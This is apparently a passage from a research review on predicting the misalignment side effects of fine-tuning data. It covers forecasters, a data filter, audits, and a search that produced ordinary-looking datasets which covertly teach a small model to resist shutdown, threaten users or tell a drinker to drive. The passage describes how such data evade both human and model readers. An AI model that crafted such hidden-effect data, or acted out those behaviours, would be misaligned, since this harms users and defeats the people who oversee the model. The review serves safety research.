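The base rate alone has an AUROC of 0.713, higher than that of any frontier model prompted directly. But the base rate is the same for every dataset, so a team can't use it to predict which of two datasets is more likely to cause sycophancy. Chen and colleagues therefore also calculated AUROC separately within each failure mode and within each dataset, using a version of the forecaster fitted on slightly less data.

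| Signals | All cases | Within a failure mode | Within a dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.713 | 0.500 | 0.824 |
| Base rate and prior tendency | 0.736 | 0.700 | 0.841 |
| All four | 0.797 | 0.792 | 0.841 |

Reading the data helps to identify which datasets are dangerous, but not which failures a given dataset will cause, which the base rate and prior tendency predict just as well. The forecaster also barely distinguishes between models, because only the prior tendency depends on the model. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the forecaster mostly estimates how dangerous a dataset is.

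The failure mode accounted for 8% of the variation in outcomes across the training cases, the dataset for 33% and the model for 19%. The remaining 40% depended on the combination of model and dataset. Some of that is noise, but a forecaster that reads the data and ignores the model can't predict any of it. A model's activations on a dataset depend on both, so they might help predict the part that isn't noise.

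### Using forecasts to clean a dataset

The same team turned the forecaster into a filter. It lists the failures that a dataset is likely to cause, and a language model deletes the rows that show them. The filter deleted 244 of 1,000 UltraChat conversations, all of which had passed OpenAI's moderation filter. The table shows how much training then raised the rate of misaligned multiple-choice answers, averaged over 15 failure modes with decreases counted as zero.

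| Added misalignment (percentage points) | All data | Forecast-based filter | 244 random rows deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.05 | 0.92 | 4.08 |
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.71 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 0.73 |

The filter lowered misalignment on these models and a fourth compared with using all the data, but deleting random rows worked better on GPT-4.1. Most of the reductions are tiny, and deleting random rows doubled the effect on Qwen3.5-4B, so chance may matter as much as the choice of rows. When the researchers replaced a tenth of the data with sycophantic business advice, which gave the filter more to remove, it reduced the added misalignment by 26% on one model and 59% on another.

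An audit of GPT-4.1's behaviour in conversation showed no clear benefit from filtering the training data. The researchers used Petri, an Anthropic tool in which one model talks to the target for up to 30 turns and another rates how concerning the target's behaviour is, from 1 to 10. GPT-4.1 scored 2.82 before training, 2.95 after training on all the data and 2.91 after training on the filtered data. The last two scores are statistically indistinguishable. In audits of up to 10 turns, the filtered version did slightly worse than the unfiltered one.

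This matters for the forecasts too, because the benchmark checks them only against multiple-choice answers. A forecaster could predict those answers well and still be wrong about what users would see.

### Datasets built to surprise their readers

A careful reader can see most of the flaws in the benchmark's datasets. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) instead searched for ordinary-looking data with effects that a reader would not expect. They produced 6,575 datasets of about 150 examples each. Every dataset teaches Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, at least one of eight target behaviours, such as resisting shutdown, threatening the user or answering as if it lived in the nineteenth century.

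One dataset consists of casual, friendly help with cooking and children's arithmetic. After training on it, the model told a user who had drunk two glasses of wine, "You can definitely drive home". It scored 0.22 for encouraging drink-driving on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.10 for the untrained model.

Ye and colleagues found this dataset with an evolutionary search:

1. A language model writes 200 short descriptions of possible datasets. Half aim at the target behaviour indirectly, and half cover unrelated subjects.
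2. Another model writes three datasets from each description.
3. The researchers fine-tune Qwen3-1.7B on each dataset and measure the behaviour. Language-model judges rate how natural the data look and how unexpected the effect would be.
4. The best descriptions survive, and a language model makes small edits to promising ones to produce the next generation.

They fine-tuned on about 190,000 datasets over 40 generations for each behaviour. They also trained a model to rewrite ordinary answers, rewarding each rewrite by how much a training step on it would favour the target behaviour. Two other methods came from research on subliminal learning. In one, a teacher model with a system prompt for the behaviour writes answers, and filters remove any that reveal the behaviour. The other applies Logit-Linear Selection to single answers instead of preference pairs.

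A long search can exploit the weaknesses of its judges, so different and stronger models scored the results. To enter the collection, a dataset had to raise the target behaviour, but it did not have to fool these new judges. They tried to predict the effects in two ways:

- Three versions of GPT-5.6 each chose one behaviour from a list of the eight. All three missed the target for 20% of the datasets.
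- Claude Opus 4.8 could name any four behaviours, without a list. Its best guess fully matched the target for 19% of the datasets, partly for 37%, weakly for 25% and not at all for 19%.

These figures don't measure how often a model would miss a problem in ordinary data, because the search favoured datasets that are hard to read. In some of the misses, the model correctly predicted a different effect. In a sample of 540 datasets from a later version of the collection, all three GPT-5.6 models missed the target for 44%. When Ye and colleagues accepted predictions of any behaviour that the dataset caused, this fell to 28%.

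Twenty-one machine-learning researchers read datasets from a set of 64 and predicted which of the eight behaviours each would teach a model. They named a real effect 63% of the time, compared with 86% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 50% for random guesses. These scores are hard to compare because 43 of the 64 datasets made the model resist shutdown. Someone who always gave that answer would be right at least 67% of the time without reading the data, and GPT-5.6 Sol gave it often. When only the target behaviour counted as correct, the researchers were right 21% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 57%, compared with 12.5% for random guesses. GPT-5.6 Sol's advantage over people therefore doesn't depend on that one answer. However, a team with its own dataset would not have a list of eight behaviours to choose from.

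Most of the effects also appeared in models other than Qwen3-1.7B. When Ye and colleagues trained five other Llama and Qwen models, 72% of the datasets raised the target behaviour in all five. The share was only 53% for the datasets that all three GPT-5.6 models had missed, so the effects that are hardest to spot also depend more on the model being trained. Both figures may be too high, because the researchers later found that ordinary training data could also raise some behaviours above the threshold.

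Retraining the same model on the same data did not always reproduce the effect. Of the 540 datasets in the later sample, 66% passed the stricter test for their target behaviour a second time. The failures were mostly datasets with weak effects. Whether these datasets pass depends partly on chance in training, so the best possible forecast for them is a probability.

### The missing comparison with MDF

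Neither study compares MDF with forecasts made by reading the data. Chen and colleagues left MDF out because of their proprietary models, but GPT-4.1 is the only proprietary model among the five in their test set, so they could have run MDF on the other four.

They describe the prior tendency, the model's rate of misaligned multiple-choice answers before training, as the closest substitute they could test without activations. They report that it has an AUROC of only 0.410 by itself. This is not evidence against MDF, because the prior tendency ignores the dataset and so gives the same forecast for harmless geography questions as for sycophantic business advice.

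Researchers could compare MDF directly with the four-signal forecaster on the four open models. For each dataset, they would inject the mean activation into the frozen model, ask the 200 questions for each failure mode and record the rise in misaligned answers. They would then subtract the rise caused by injecting the mean activations of harmless datasets. They would choose the scaling coefficient using only the training models, and compare the two methods within each failure mode, where knowing the base rate does not help.

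The most informative step would be to add MDF's result to the logistic regression as a fifth signal. If this improved forecasts for held-out models and datasets, activations would contain information that the reader had missed, even if MDF alone did worse than the reader. Otherwise, a team could skip recording activations, at least for data like these.

The comparison should also include the surprising datasets that all three GPT-5.6 models missed, and lists of numbers, from which a reader can infer little. SALVE, which uses gradients to recover a teacher's prompt, could be tested on the same data.

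### Short trials of training

A team can also train for a short time and predict the final result. *TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) does this for scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. It combines 14 statistics of the dataset, such as its size and share of near-duplicates, with 10 measurements from the first 100 training steps, such as how quickly and steadily the loss falls. A predictor learns from earlier runs how these relate to the final score.

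On 370 held-out runs of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the root-mean-square error was 1.47 points with both the dataset statistics and the trial, 3.50 with only the statistics, and 3.38 with only the trial, so each contributes information that the other lacks. The trial also uses the learning rate and other settings of the planned run, which MDF and the data readers leave out. But the method needs many completed runs to learn from, over 1,300 in this experiment, and Luo and colleagues warn that it is not a safety filter.

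Doubling the trial to 200 steps hardly improved the forecasts. Luo, Wang and Tang (2026), in *A Risk Decomposition Framework for Pre-Hoc Fine-Tuning Prediction*, give a theoretical reason to expect such diminishing returns. They split the expected squared error of the best possible forecast into a part that no trial can reduce and a part that shrinks as the trial gets longer. Under certain assumptions about the later stages of training, the second part falls no faster than a power of the trial's length c, such as c^(−0.5). With that exponent, halving the second part requires a trial four times as long.

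A single training step on each example is enough to forecast some effects. Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, predict which passages a fine-tuned model will be able to repeat word for word. They measure how far a passage can be compressed, how high the original model's loss on it is, and how much one gradient step on the passage would lower that loss. A classifier trained on the results of one earlier fine-tuning run turns these measurements into a forecast.

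For Pythia 1.4B and ordinary web text, compressibility alone predicted memorisation with an AUROC of 0.615, compared with 0.962 for the loss measurements and 0.996 for the gradient measurements. The model's loss was therefore a very good predictor without using its activations, while the text alone was a poor one. Memorisation is easier to predict than a hidden trait, though, because it concerns one passage at a time and the loss on that passage measures something closely related.

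Researchers could also use a short trial to forecast side effects, by asking the partly trained model the same questions they ask the finished one. The datasets in this section are too small to test this idea. With the settings for open models, training takes about 95 steps on Chen and colleagues' 1,000 examples and about 75 steps on Ye and colleagues' 150 examples, so a 100-step trial would be longer than either full training run.
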